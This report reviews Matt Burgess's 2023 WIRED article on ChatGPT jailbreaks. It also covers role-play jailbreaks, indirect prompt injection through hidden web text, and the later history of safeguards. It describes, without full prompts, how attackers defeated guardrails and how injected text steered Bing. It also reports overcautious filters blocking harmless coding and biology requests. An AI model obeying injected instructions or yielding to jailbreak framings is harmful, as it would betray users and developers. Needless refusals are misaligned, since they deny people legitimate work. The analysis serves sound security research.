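# Matt Burgess's 2023 Reporting on ChatGPT Jailbreaks

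## What the April 2023 article reported

"The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started," published by the technology magazine WIRED on 13 April 2023, describes security researchers and technologists who get chatbots to break their safety rules. They warn that rushing such systems into everyday products would give criminals new openings. Its author, Matt Burgess, became a senior writer on the magazine's security desk in October 2021, covering data, privacy and surveillance, as Ahmed (2021) reported in *Burgess to become Wired senior writer*. The article's central figure is Alex Polyakov, chief executive of Adversa AI, which tests AI systems for weaknesses. Polyakov said that a single prompt design had drawn forbidden answers from OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing chat, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude.

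### Why chatbots refuse

OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier, on 30 November 2022. Chatbots like it run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. This initial training does not teach the model to refuse requests. Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* that a "raw" model will produce whatever the user asks for, including hate speech, as far as its training text allows. Refusals come from guardrails, the measures that keep a chatbot from giving forbidden answers. The two main ones are safety training and filters.

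OpenAI (2022) described the training when it announced ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers to the same message by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores answers. Finally, the company adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to produce higher-scoring answers. This training makes refusals more likely, but it doesn't add a rule that checks every request. OpenAI also added a separate filter to warn about or block some unsafe text. It expected the filter to miss some unsafe text and flag some harmless text, and wrote that the model itself would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions".

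OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In the announcement, it wrote that more than fifty experts had red-teamed the model, meaning they attacked it to find its weaknesses. During training, its engineers had added an extra reward for refusing forbidden requests, and they applied the same signal to permitted requests so that the model would not learn to refuse those too. By OpenAI's measure, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to respond to requests for disallowed content. The announcement gave no comparable figure for deliberate attempts to defeat the training, but OpenAI acknowledged there that "jailbreaks" still existed, a month before Burgess reported the same basic weakness.

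### Jailbreaks and injections

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. The word comes from iPhone owners who got around Apple's restrictions to add their own apps, according to *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023).

Prompt injection is text that makes an application built on a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or its user's. The name is modeled on SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Rossi and colleagues describe an early case in which a user got Bing chat to disclose its internal name, Sydney, and the private instructions that governed its answers, shortly after Microsoft launched it in early 2023.

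In that case the attacker typed the prompt directly into the chatbot. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead hides text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described this form of the attack in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*, arguing that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions".

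Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, supplied a harmless example that spring. He added an instruction to his online biography asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output, in white text that software could read but human visitors could not see. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* quoted a later machine-written biography that praised his awards and regretted that none of them was for his work with cows. It would have been a jailbreak if Narayanan had coaxed Bing into writing something its rules forbade, and only he would have seen the answer. With the hidden line, anybody who asked Bing about him could receive text he had steered, without doing anything unusual or knowing why it mentioned cows.

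Writers at the time used "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" loosely. MIT Technology Review explained jailbreaking using the term "prompt injections". Rossi and colleagues, who count many jailbreaks as direct prompt injections, observe that the two terms had become more or less synonymous on internet forums. The difference matters for judging Burgess's article because a jailbreak mostly produces text that the user asked for, while stealing other people's data depends far more on injection.

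### DAN and the people who collected it

The best-known jailbreaks of the period were role-play jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character who can ignore the model's rules. The most famous family was called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced its spread in *Do Anything Now*. The earliest version they found appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and about a month later variants were appearing on other forums and on Discord. The basic versions did little more than assign the character and insist on its freedom. A second family added other kinds of pressure and averaged 934 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with 426 for the basic versions.

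Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts. Of these, 632 shared a jailbreak only once, which the researchers took as a sign that amateurs wrote most of the jailbreaks. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for over 100 days. One Reddit forum about jailbreaking drew 12,800 members in six months.

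Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set up a website for jailbreaks, Jailbreak Chat, in early 2023. Visitors could add jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Albert told Metz that getting an answer the model would otherwise withhold felt like unlocking the next level of a video game.

### What Burgess wrote and what his sources claimed

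This account relies on published summaries of the article. The most useful independent one is SoS-VO's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*, a digest on a website for security researchers. According to the digest, Polyakov needed "a couple of hours" to break GPT-4 in March, after which the chatbot made inappropriate remarks, wrote phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) and supported violence. He then developed what he called a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works on many models. Safety testers later used the phrase for a jailbreak that works for many forbidden requests on one system.

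Adversa AI's own account of the couple of hours is slightly different. *Universal LLM Jailbreak*, a report the company published on the same day as the article, dates its first GPT-4 jailbreak to two hours after the model's public release, whereas SoS-VO's figure is for how long the work took. The two accounts are compatible, but neither gives the number of failed attempts.

According to SoS-VO, people were mainly using both kinds of attack to get around content filters, but security researchers feared that the rush to deploy generative AI would raise the risk of criminals stealing data and causing havoc online. Adversa AI's *Towards Trusted AI Week 16* (2023), a news digest from a week later, also lists the risk of worms, attacks that copy themselves from one system to the next. Adversa was an interested party because it was summarising an article about its own chief executive.

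Judging by SoS-VO, the article's own framing was that jailbreaks and prompt injection are both a form of hacking that uses carefully worded sentences instead of code. It defined the two side by side, under a headline suggesting that much more was coming. The demonstrations came from Polyakov, who ran a company that sold protection against such attacks. Security researchers, including Polyakov, forecast a danger to the public, expecting "toy" examples to turn into real crime as businesses adopted the models. SoS-VO describes no theft that had already taken place.

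### How far Adversa's test went

According to Adversa's report, its staff built the universal jailbreak by combining role-play with tricks that people had used decades earlier against the first content-moderation filters. They developed the prompt using one question, how to hotwire a car, and then tried it on the four chatbots.

Adversa said the new prompt worked "perfectly" on GPT-4 and without any changes on Bard. It wrote that many methods that easily got past ChatGPT's restrictions had failed on Claude, and it praised Anthropic for what looked like safety designed into the model from the start. The new prompt still worked on Claude. The failure of the other methods suggests that guardrails already differed a good deal between companies in the spring of 2023.

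Bing gave the hotwiring details only after a request for more, and it was then found to explain hotwiring without a jailbreak, so that trial could not test the method. The testers switched to a question about making an illegal drug. They first confirmed that Bing would refuse it when asked plainly, and then got an answer with the jailbreak. This was good practice, but the report describes such a check only for Bing, not for the other three models. Adversa's later digest of the WIRED article says the jailbreak tricked "multiple" models into explaining both car theft and drug-making, but the original report shows the drug question only for Bing.

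The evidence consists of screenshots. Adversa reported no repeated trials or success rate, which is a gap because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT's answers could change when a user tried the same prompt again. Bing chat ran on GPT-4, so the four chatbots covered only three companies' models. No test supported the "and Beyond" in the report's full title. Adversa described the prompt as a proof of concept that was "not perfect", and PC Gamer's *It's surprisingly easy to trick an AI chatbot* soon reported that it no longer worked on ChatGPT, Bard or Bing.

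The screenshots do support the claim that one jailbreak design got at least one forbidden answer out of each product. Shen and colleagues provide much better evidence for the broader idea that jailbreaks written for one model work on others. They took 55 jailbreaks from the largest families in their collection and tested each one on six models, asking each of 390 questions five times. People had written these prompts mostly for ChatGPT, yet the most effective one on each of the other companies' models got answers at least 91% of the time. Five of the prompts got answers more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

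Those rates somewhat overstate the jailbreaks' effect, because the question set included matters such as legal advice and political lobbying, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. The researchers also left out Claude and Bing. Still, the best prompt's near-total success on GPT-3.5 is too far above 41% to be explained by the choice of questions. Polyakov was probably right that jailbreaks could transfer across the models of that generation, though his own test was too limited to establish it.

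### The same weeks in other outlets

MIT Technology Review had published the general warning on 3 April, ten days before Burgess's article, and called indirect prompt injection a far bigger problem than jailbreaking. The magazine was concerned that startups were letting chatbots book flights and manage calendars, which made these chatbots early versions of what people now call agents, language models that can act through tools. Bloomberg published Metz's story on 8 April. It covered the hobbyists and a second hidden-text experiment, in which Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech planted a false fact about his friends on his own web page and Bing repeated it a day or two later.

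Metz also reported that a jailbreak that works on one system may not work on another. Burgess's article added Polyakov's claim that a single prompt worked on competing companies' chatbots. If the same prompt jailbreaks them all, the cause is more likely to be how all the companies were building their chatbots than a fault that one vendor could fix.

The day after the article came out, the software developer Simon Willison blogged about injection attacks that pass through ChatGPT's plugins, the add-ons that connect it to other services. He worried most about the growing number of ways to combine plugins, where text arriving through one triggers actions in another. In late April, the entrepreneur Cristiano Giardina launched a site that showed the public what hidden text could do. TechRadar's *ChatGPT could be a security nightmare waiting to happen* described how 160 words hidden in a corner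 of the page made Bing chat take on its old Sydney persona for anyone who opened the site while the chatbot was reading the page. More than 1,000 people visited within a day.

Burgess covered this side of the subject in *The Security Hole at the Heart of ChatGPT and Bing*, which WIRED published on 25 May 2023. Rossi and colleagues cite it for a mild example, in which invisible text on a web page makes a chatbot reply only in emojis, and a serious one, in which the hidden text makes the chatbot send data from a victim's browser or email to wherever the attacker chooses.

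## What the people in the debate believed

OpenAI had acknowledged in March 2023 that people could still jailbreak GPT-4, so the argument that spring was mostly about how much this mattered. Polyakov saw jailbreaks as early signs of a weakness that criminals would exploit. The hobbyists thought they were testing the models for everyone's benefit, and the companies partly agreed. Narayanan and Willison thought prompt injection was the greater danger.

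### Polyakov on why trivial answers matter

Polyakov's firm, Adversa AI, wanted to show a "fundamental security vulnerability of LLMs [large language models] to logic manipulation". It had obtained answers about hotwiring a car and making a drug, but conceded in its digest of that week's news that such requests "may not seem critical". It believed the harm would depend on how a business used the model and which decisions the business left to it. Adversa expected the resulting criminal attacks to be "extremely hard to detect and prevent".

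Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot at home gets some text. If an insurer let the same model approve small claims, a claimant with the same skill might get money. This hypothetical case is the strongest form of Polyakov's argument, and the fact that a car thief can look up hotwiring elsewhere does not answer it. But Adversa offered little support for the claim that a jailbreak that works at home would also work on the insurer's system. Its test showed that models could be made to break rules their makers had trained into them. It did not cover the instructions a business gives a model, or the spending limits and human checks a careful business would add.

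Adversa also had a financial interest in its prediction, which it published on a page with a button for booking a demo. A firm that sells security testing gains when potential customers are worried, and has little reason to advertise its failed attempts. This is mainly a reason to doubt the forecast, because in April 2023 nobody could check whether future attacks would be hard to detect. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that users could manipulate the models, because OpenAI had admitted this despite its commercial interest in denying it, and Narayanan, an academic, had carried out an injection himself.

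### The hobbyists on jailbreaking as public testing

Albert enjoyed jailbreaking as a puzzle, but he also had serious reasons for it. In *Report #5*, an issue of his newsletter, Albert (2023) made his main argument, that a thousand people writing jailbreaks would find far more kinds of attack than "10 AI researchers stuck in a lab". He thought it better to find them now than in five years, when models would be stronger. He also wanted to see the "base model" beneath the safety training and learn what OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers. He hoped that a flashy jailbreak would interest people who would never read a technical forum.

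The second aim was political. He wanted OpenAI to state its values precisely and let the public comment on them. "Why does OpenAI get to determine what the model can and can't say?" he asked in Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*.

Albert told VentureBeat in March that concerns about the safety of GPT-4 were "overplayed at the moment". On 13 April, the day WIRED published Burgess's article, Albert (2023), in *Report 8*, judged GPT-4 safe enough to use and called jailbreaks a minor issue, mainly because the models of the day were so limited. He also called jailbreaks "a harbinger" of what would happen with much more powerful models that nobody could fully control. He and Polyakov agreed that the jailbreaks of 2023 mattered mainly as early examples of a later problem. Polyakov expected that problem to come from the jobs businesses would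 give to models, while Albert expected it to come from the models' growing power.

Some of Albert's readers asked why he published jailbreaks without telling OpenAI first. He replied that the company already knew about many of them, and that Vaibhav Kumar, a Georgia Tech master's student who devised one of the first GPT-4 jailbreaks, had tried to contact OpenAI weeks before Albert posted it. Albert accepted that anyone who found a way to expose users' private information should report it confidentially, but he didn't think jailbreaks were in that class. This is a fair defense of publishing a prompt that makes a chatbot swear, but it is weaker for a prompt that produces instructions for a Molotov cocktail, because publication gives the attack to people who could not have written it. According to Metz, a visitor to Albert's site had sent him such a prompt.

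There is some evidence that public testing worked. Kumar gave Vice a set of prompts that drew hateful and dangerous answers from GPT-4. When the magazine's reporters tried them again a week later, some of the answers had changed, and a request about overdosing on pills now produced advice on overcoming addiction. The fix was incomplete, since one answer began with a claim that atheists are immoral and ended with a call for tolerance and mutual respect.

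Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, was one of two researchers who gave Metz a more detached view of the hobbyists. She placed them in a tradition of breaking new technology that goes back at least to the 1950s, when people learned to manipulate the telephone system. Most of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior", though she thought others could use the same methods less playfully. She also thought jailbreaks gave early warning of how people will use a tool in ways its makers did not intend.

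Mark Riedl, who had planted the false fact that Bing repeated, expected "sort of a race" in which companies disabled some jailbreaks and users found others. Albert's experience fits this. By his own count, fewer than a tenth of the jailbreaks he had cataloged for earlier models worked on GPT-4, but he needed only about a day to turn Kumar's idea into a general jailbreak that worked on it. Riedl had used a jailbreak himself when ChatGPT refused to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, and it then picked the wrong team. His example shows that guardrails also block harmless requests, and that some people jailbreak a model only to get around an unnecessary refusal.

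Albert (2023) announced on 30 June that he had joined Anthropic as a prompt engineer. In a 2024 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Interpreter*, he said that trying to jailbreak each new Claude model was now part of his job and that it was still "a little bit of a puzzle". He now leads Claude Relations at the company, which involves helping developers build products with its models, according to the conference organizer AI Engineer.

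### The companies on learning from attacks

OpenAI's public position was close to Albert's. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from how they used them. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI was adding known jailbreaks to its training data in the hope that ChatGPT would learn to resist them. It was also using other chatbots to look for ways to break ChatGPT, a method called adversarial training. But the spokesperson also said that users who kept sending prompts that broke OpenAI's policies would get a warning or a suspension, and perhaps a ban.

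Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more welcoming of public jailbreaking. On 16 March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, he shared one of Albert's posts about jailbreaks and wrote, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models". He expected the stakes to go up "a *lot*" over time, which would make it critical for models to withstand determined attack. The strongest version of this argument is that the public should find faults while a model can do little damage, although this also exposes the public to those faults. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher who had attacked GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, was among those who doubted that the company's private testing was enough. Vice quoted him as calling red teaming incredibly important but "far from sufficient".

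Brockman had also written that OpenAI was considering a bounty program or a network of red teamers. On 11 April OpenAI (2023) announced a bounty program that offered $200 to $20,000 for reports of security flaws but did not cover jailbreaks. Daily Maverick (2023) reported that OpenAI had also excluded questions that led a model to write malicious code or say bad things to a user. Vumetric's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with rewards up to $20K* (2023) gives the company's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That is a sensible reason for not paying per jailbreak, but in giving it OpenAI conceded much of Polyakov's claim that the weakness was fundamental.

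Albert called the program "lip service". He suspected that OpenAI was grateful to have its red teaming done for free, though he admitted that he had benefited too. He agreed that nobody could reward every variation on a jailbreak, but pointed out that the same themes and tactics kept recurring. He reasoned that OpenAI must have measured GPT-4's 82% improvement on a finite sample of requests, so it could pay people whose jailbreaks were included in the next sample. Later that year OpenAI (2023) invited outside experts to apply to join a Red Teaming Network. This was the other half of Brockman's idea, though a network that requires an application is less democratic than a website where anybody can post a jailbreak.

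Google and OpenAI declined to tell MIT Technology Review how they were fixing the flaws. Microsoft said it was working with its developers to monitor and reduce misuse. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who led Microsoft's AI security efforts, said, "There is no silver bullet at this point." He would not comment on whether his team had found any indirect prompt injection before Microsoft launched Bing chat.

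Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark went further than the rest by saying, in Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023), that AI systems would need third-party assessment both before and after release. He was discussing a public red-teaming event planned for the hacker convention DEF CON, which he described as practice at something that "hasn't really been done before".

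### Narayanan and Willison on the wrong alarm

In April 2023 Narayanan criticized the companies for a "whack-a-mole approach to security vulnerabilities in chatbots" and said they should do more research before attacks appeared. In December he also argued against the alarm about jailbreaks in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, which he wrote with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and the philosopher Seth Lazar. They used "model alignment" to mean methods that change the model itself, above all safety training based on human ratings, and excluded filters that use a second model.

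Narayanan and colleagues argued that safety training had largely stopped chatbots from repeating offensive stereotypes in answer to innocent prompts. Earlier models picked up these stereotypes from their training text and repeated them so readily that no company could sensibly offer one to the general public. Meta released a model called Galactica shortly before ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it tended to produce biased nonsense. Narayanan and colleagues considered jailbreaks a different matter because users carry them out deliberately. They thought it "silly" to blame a developer when users trick a chatbot into insulting them, and they complained of "a genre of misguided research and journalism" that ignored the difference.

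The complaint fits Polyakov's demonstrations in Burgess's article, since they were all deliberate and only he received the answers. It does not fit the article's warning about stolen data, because someone who loses data to a hidden prompt has not tricked anyone.

Narayanan and colleagues argued that people serious about doing harm have other ways to get a model without guardrails. A government can train its own. A scammer with a small budget can pay somebody to strip the safety training from an open model, which anyone can download and modify. Research at the time suggested that customers could also remove it from some closed models. The group therefore argued that society should prepare for models without guardrails by protecting attackers' likely targets, such as social media and widely used software.

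This argument is persuasive about scams, which do not need the best model available. It is less persuasive about tasks that only the newest closed models can do. Until an open model can do them too, the closed models' guardrails do hinder a small group that cannot train its own model.

That leaves ordinary users who occasionally misbehave, such as a teenager who wants dozens of abusive messages that seem to come from different people. The three argued that safety training helps with such users because they rely on finished products, and the company behind a product can also watch for known attacks and block people who break its terms.

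Narayanan and colleagues mainly compared chatbot jailbreaks to failures in content moderation, the work of finding and removing harmful posts on social media. A single failure in software security can be catastrophic and impossible to undo, whereas a post that moderators miss usually does little damage by itself, although many such failures can add up. They thought jailbreaks were more like missed posts. They even thought chatbots had an advantage over moderation, because a trained model can sometimes recognize a kind of harm that its developers never considered, while moderators tend to react late.

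They limited the comparison with moderation to chatbots that only produce text. They wrote that software security is the right model for an assistant with access to someone's email and documents, where "prompt injection is a serious risk". They also expected the comparison to fit less well as AI systems gained autonomy.

Willison (2023) had made nearly the same distinction eight months earlier in *Prompt injection*. He gave the example of a translation program that a user tricks into talking like a pirate, and wrote that "it's not a crisis" if only that user sees the result. His example of a dangerous case was a prototype assistant, built by the developer Justin Alvey, that could search Alvey's email and send replies. Willison wrote that, by default, nothing would stop it from obeying an incoming email that told it to forward interesting messages to a stranger and then delete the evidence.

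Willison was more pessimistic about defenses than Narayanan and colleagues. He thought filters might stop 95% of attacks, but an attacker would look for the other 5% and probably share it on Reddit. As partial remedies, he suggested that assistants show users the text they were working from and ask before doing anything risky. A year later, in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) was still complaining that people used "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking.

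### The two questions that divided them

One question was whether developers could fix the weakness. In 2023, Albert and Riedl expected an endless contest between developers and jailbreakers, OpenAI was relying on more training, and Willison knew of no fully reliable protection against prompt injection. In December 2023, Narayanan and colleagues wanted to wait and see. In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor described jailbreaks as "potentially fixable" in *AI safety is not a model property*.

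Willison has changed his views the most since then. In June 2026, after 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from one email assistant had all failed, he granted in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* that the labs' training seemed to make injection much harder. He also has somewhat less confidence in asking users for permission. In a study that Anthropic described that August, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a plainly dangerous command, and he accepted that an automatic check was better than constant requests for approval. He still would not rely on either where an attack could do irreversible damage, and he wants developers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

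Albert has changed his emphasis too. In April 2023 he listed a second model that screens inputs and outputs among measures that were "just patches" and that attackers might get around. By 2024 he was recommending such a screen to developers as the best and easiest defense. By then he worked for a company that sold a suitable model, so his advice should be treated with the same care as Polyakov's. A recent report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is compatible with both of Albert's views. CNAS (2026) considers all models vulnerable in principle but thinks developers can make attacks very difficult in practice.

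The other question was whether jailbreaks lead to serious harm, and fixing every jailbreak would not answer it. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of phishing emails, which were among the things Polyakov had made GPT-4 produce. Such an email can look just like an ordinary one, with the malicious part on the linked page, which the model has no access to. To avoid ever writing one, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. They concluded that the main defenses against misuse, such as email scanners, must be outside the model.

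A dispute in June 2026 centered on the same difficulty. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company believed the reason was a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. The security specialist Katie Moussouris, who reviewed the government's report, said the model had refused to examine some code for security problems but had agreed to fix it. Willison sided with her in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, because defenders need a model to fix insecure code.

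Narayanan and Kapoor still preferred defenses spread across society to a single point of control in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later exchange about their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The security engineer Eric Rescorla came to a similar view in a 2026 policy paper, writing that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users".

OpenAI's practice has moved toward the distinction that Willison and Narayanan drew. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time. That program excludes jailbreaks, but the company also runs occasional private bounties for particular kinds of harm, including answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. In those cases the forbidden answer is itself the danger, a view that Polyakov did not argue for and that Narayanan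 and Kapoor resist. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2024 that the information is already on the internet and that the hard part is the laboratory work, so they want to find out whether a model can help with that work.

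## Whether the weakness could be repaired

When Adversa's prompt no longer worked for the PC Gamer writer, he searched for other jailbreaks and found a great many. One got ChatGPT to explain briefly how he might start making illegal drugs, which it had refused to discuss when he asked directly. He added that anyone could find more detailed instructions through Google.

Both sides of the argument could use this result. The prompt had probably stopped working because the companies responded to it, which suggests they could deal with a publicized jailbreak quickly. But the writer found a partial replacement through a web search, which fits Riedl's prediction of a race. The retest was also too small to prove much, since ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Nor could it show whether the companies were getting ahead, which would require measuring how many jailbreaks still worked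 after a fix and how much effort a new one took.

### Fixes and rewordings in 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) cited both Burgess's article and Adversa's report, and did the systematic testing that Adversa had not. They collected 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. These should have been hard targets, because the developers had used such examples to guide their safety training. When the requests were made without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude v1.3 answered none.

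The researchers took their public jailbreaks from Albert's site as it stood on 13 April, the day WIRED published the article. The most successful of these, a role-play jailbreak, worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3, which Anthropic announced five days after the article. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude specifically against harmful role-play. The training went too far, since Claude refused even a harmless request presented in the same role-play. Claude also remained vulnerable to other attacks, and each of the 32 requests succeeded on both models under at least one of the attacks the researchers tried.

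Counting a request as lost if any attack works is fair because a real attacker can also try many. The best single attack succeeded nearly as often as all of them combined, at 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude. Results were similar on a second set of 317 requests that the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks. They did not grade the answers for accuracy, so the figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not whether the answers were usable.

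Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of the weakness. One is that the goals of training can conflict. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make refusing conflict with the first two goals. The other is that safety training is narrower than the model's abilities. A model learns from an enormous range of text, so it can understand requests in forms it was never taught to refuse. GPT-3.5 resisted some attacks only because it could not understand them, whereas GPT-4 understood them and answered.

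The researchers argued that larger models would not solve the problem and might make it worse. They also expected filters to fail if they ran on a less capable model than the one they protected. The researchers had no access to the companies' training, so their explanations of the causes remained hypotheses. The attacks they built from those hypotheses worked, which is some evidence for them.

Shen and colleagues, who tracked jailbreaks over time, found that one of the five most effective in their collection had been online for over 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreaks worked less than a tenth of the time. But the success rate of the most effective jailbreaks rose from 48% to 86% when the researchers changed a tenth of the words. The new safeguard, which OpenAI had not disclosed, seems to have depended heavily on particular wordings.

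Separate filters did little at that stage. Shen and colleagues tried three, and the best, OpenAI's moderation tool, lowered the jailbreaks' success rate by nine percentage points. The other two lowered it by three points or less.

### Two meanings of "universal"

Later claims about repair are easy to misread because safety testers now use "universal jailbreak" differently from Polyakov, who meant a prompt that works on several companies' chatbots. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the term for a prompt that works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one.

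The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, uses the word in the same way. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of its red team contrasted a single toxic remark with "a recipe you can use to consistently get out harmful, accurate information". In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject such as biology or hacking.

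The new sense matters more to developers because serious misuse takes many steps. OpenAI estimates that getting meaningful help with a cyberattack from a model takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. A reusable jailbreak saves the attacker from having to find a new one for each exchange, which would be slow.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which the company is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it opens up, how little work it needs and how easily others can obtain it. Adversa's 2023 prompt would probably score high on the last two, since it was short and public. It would score low on the first, because a car thief could already look up hotwiring.

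### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the clearest measure of progress. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as the institute's first public overview of its results, covering two years of testing. The institute found universal jailbreaks, in the newer sense, for every system whose safeguards it tested, though this does not mean that one prompt worked on all of them. The answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

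The amount of work involved had changed. The institute compared two leading systems, which it did not name, released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness on the first system, but more than seven hours on the second, which required a new jailbreak. The institute expected a novice to need far longer. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects, and two systems are weak evidence of a trend. Still, a fortyfold increase in effort suggests that developers were doing more than blocking individual prompts.

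The record in 2026 is more mixed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden hacking content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT. That looks like no improvement on the seven hours in the earlier test, but that test covered biology, which usually has stronger guardrails than hacking.

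OpenAI then gave GPT-5.6, released in July, its most extensive safeguards yet. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks did not noticeably weaken the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to block each one it received, though the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. But the testers, unlike criminals, could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that checked for violations, and could see immediately which attempts it had flagged.

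GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, resisted jailbreaks much better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the previous family. The rise was larger in one set of high-risk biology tests, from 5.8% to 97.3%. The company attributes the improvement to new ways of training the model itself. If so, it is the best evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Wei and colleagues, which is that safety training could never do much better than it did in 2023.

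OpenAI chose those tests, which used known jailbreaks and so could not cover undiscovered ones. Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to unlock forbidden behavior while leaving the model able to do the task well. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and the company added defenses against them. It still thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this type.

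### Filters and their cost to harmless users

Much of the extra effort that experts need comes from filters, which have improved greatly since Shen and colleagues tested them. Anthropic uses smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to check users' requests and the model's answers and block anything that looks dangerous. OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to check whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or hacking. If it does, a second model reasons about whether the answer breaks the rules.

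OpenAI has also added classifiers that monitor the internal activity of its larger models as they generate text. If the activity resembles the kind that precedes a harmful answer, the system pauses the output until another check is complete. This partly meets Wei and colleagues' objection to weaker filters, because the classifier draws on the guarded model's own processing.

One of OpenAI's experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the outer layers add. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the best jailbreak it found let the model complete 83% of a set of hacking tasks, almost exactly what the model managed without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the model completed 10%, and after further repairs it completed none. The model's own training had offered hardly any resistance, and the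 filters stopped most of the attack. The final result covers only that jailbreak, and the UK institute found others.

Filters can also block harmless requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more of the harmful ones, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The dispute over that model in June showed how a repair can widen the margin further. Researchers at Amazon had reported the technique that led to the US government's order, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the remedy as a single filter tuned to that technique.

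Anthropic says the new filter stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags routine coding and debugging more often. The company said the technique had reached only into the safety margin, and that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. If so, programmers were interrupted more often to block a jailbreak that posed little danger. The repair was also narrow, which recalls Narayanan's complaint about whack-a-mole. Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

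Biologists had a similar experience. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it knowingly accepted many false alarms and sent the blocked questions to a less capable model. It judged that the risk of catastrophic misuse in biology justified the frustration.

In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, OpenAI's Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as both safer with harmful requests and less prone to unnecessary refusals. That may hold across all subjects, but in biology the company's own tests also show a slight increase in wrongful refusals. OpenAI separately warned that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including some with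 no obvious link to security.

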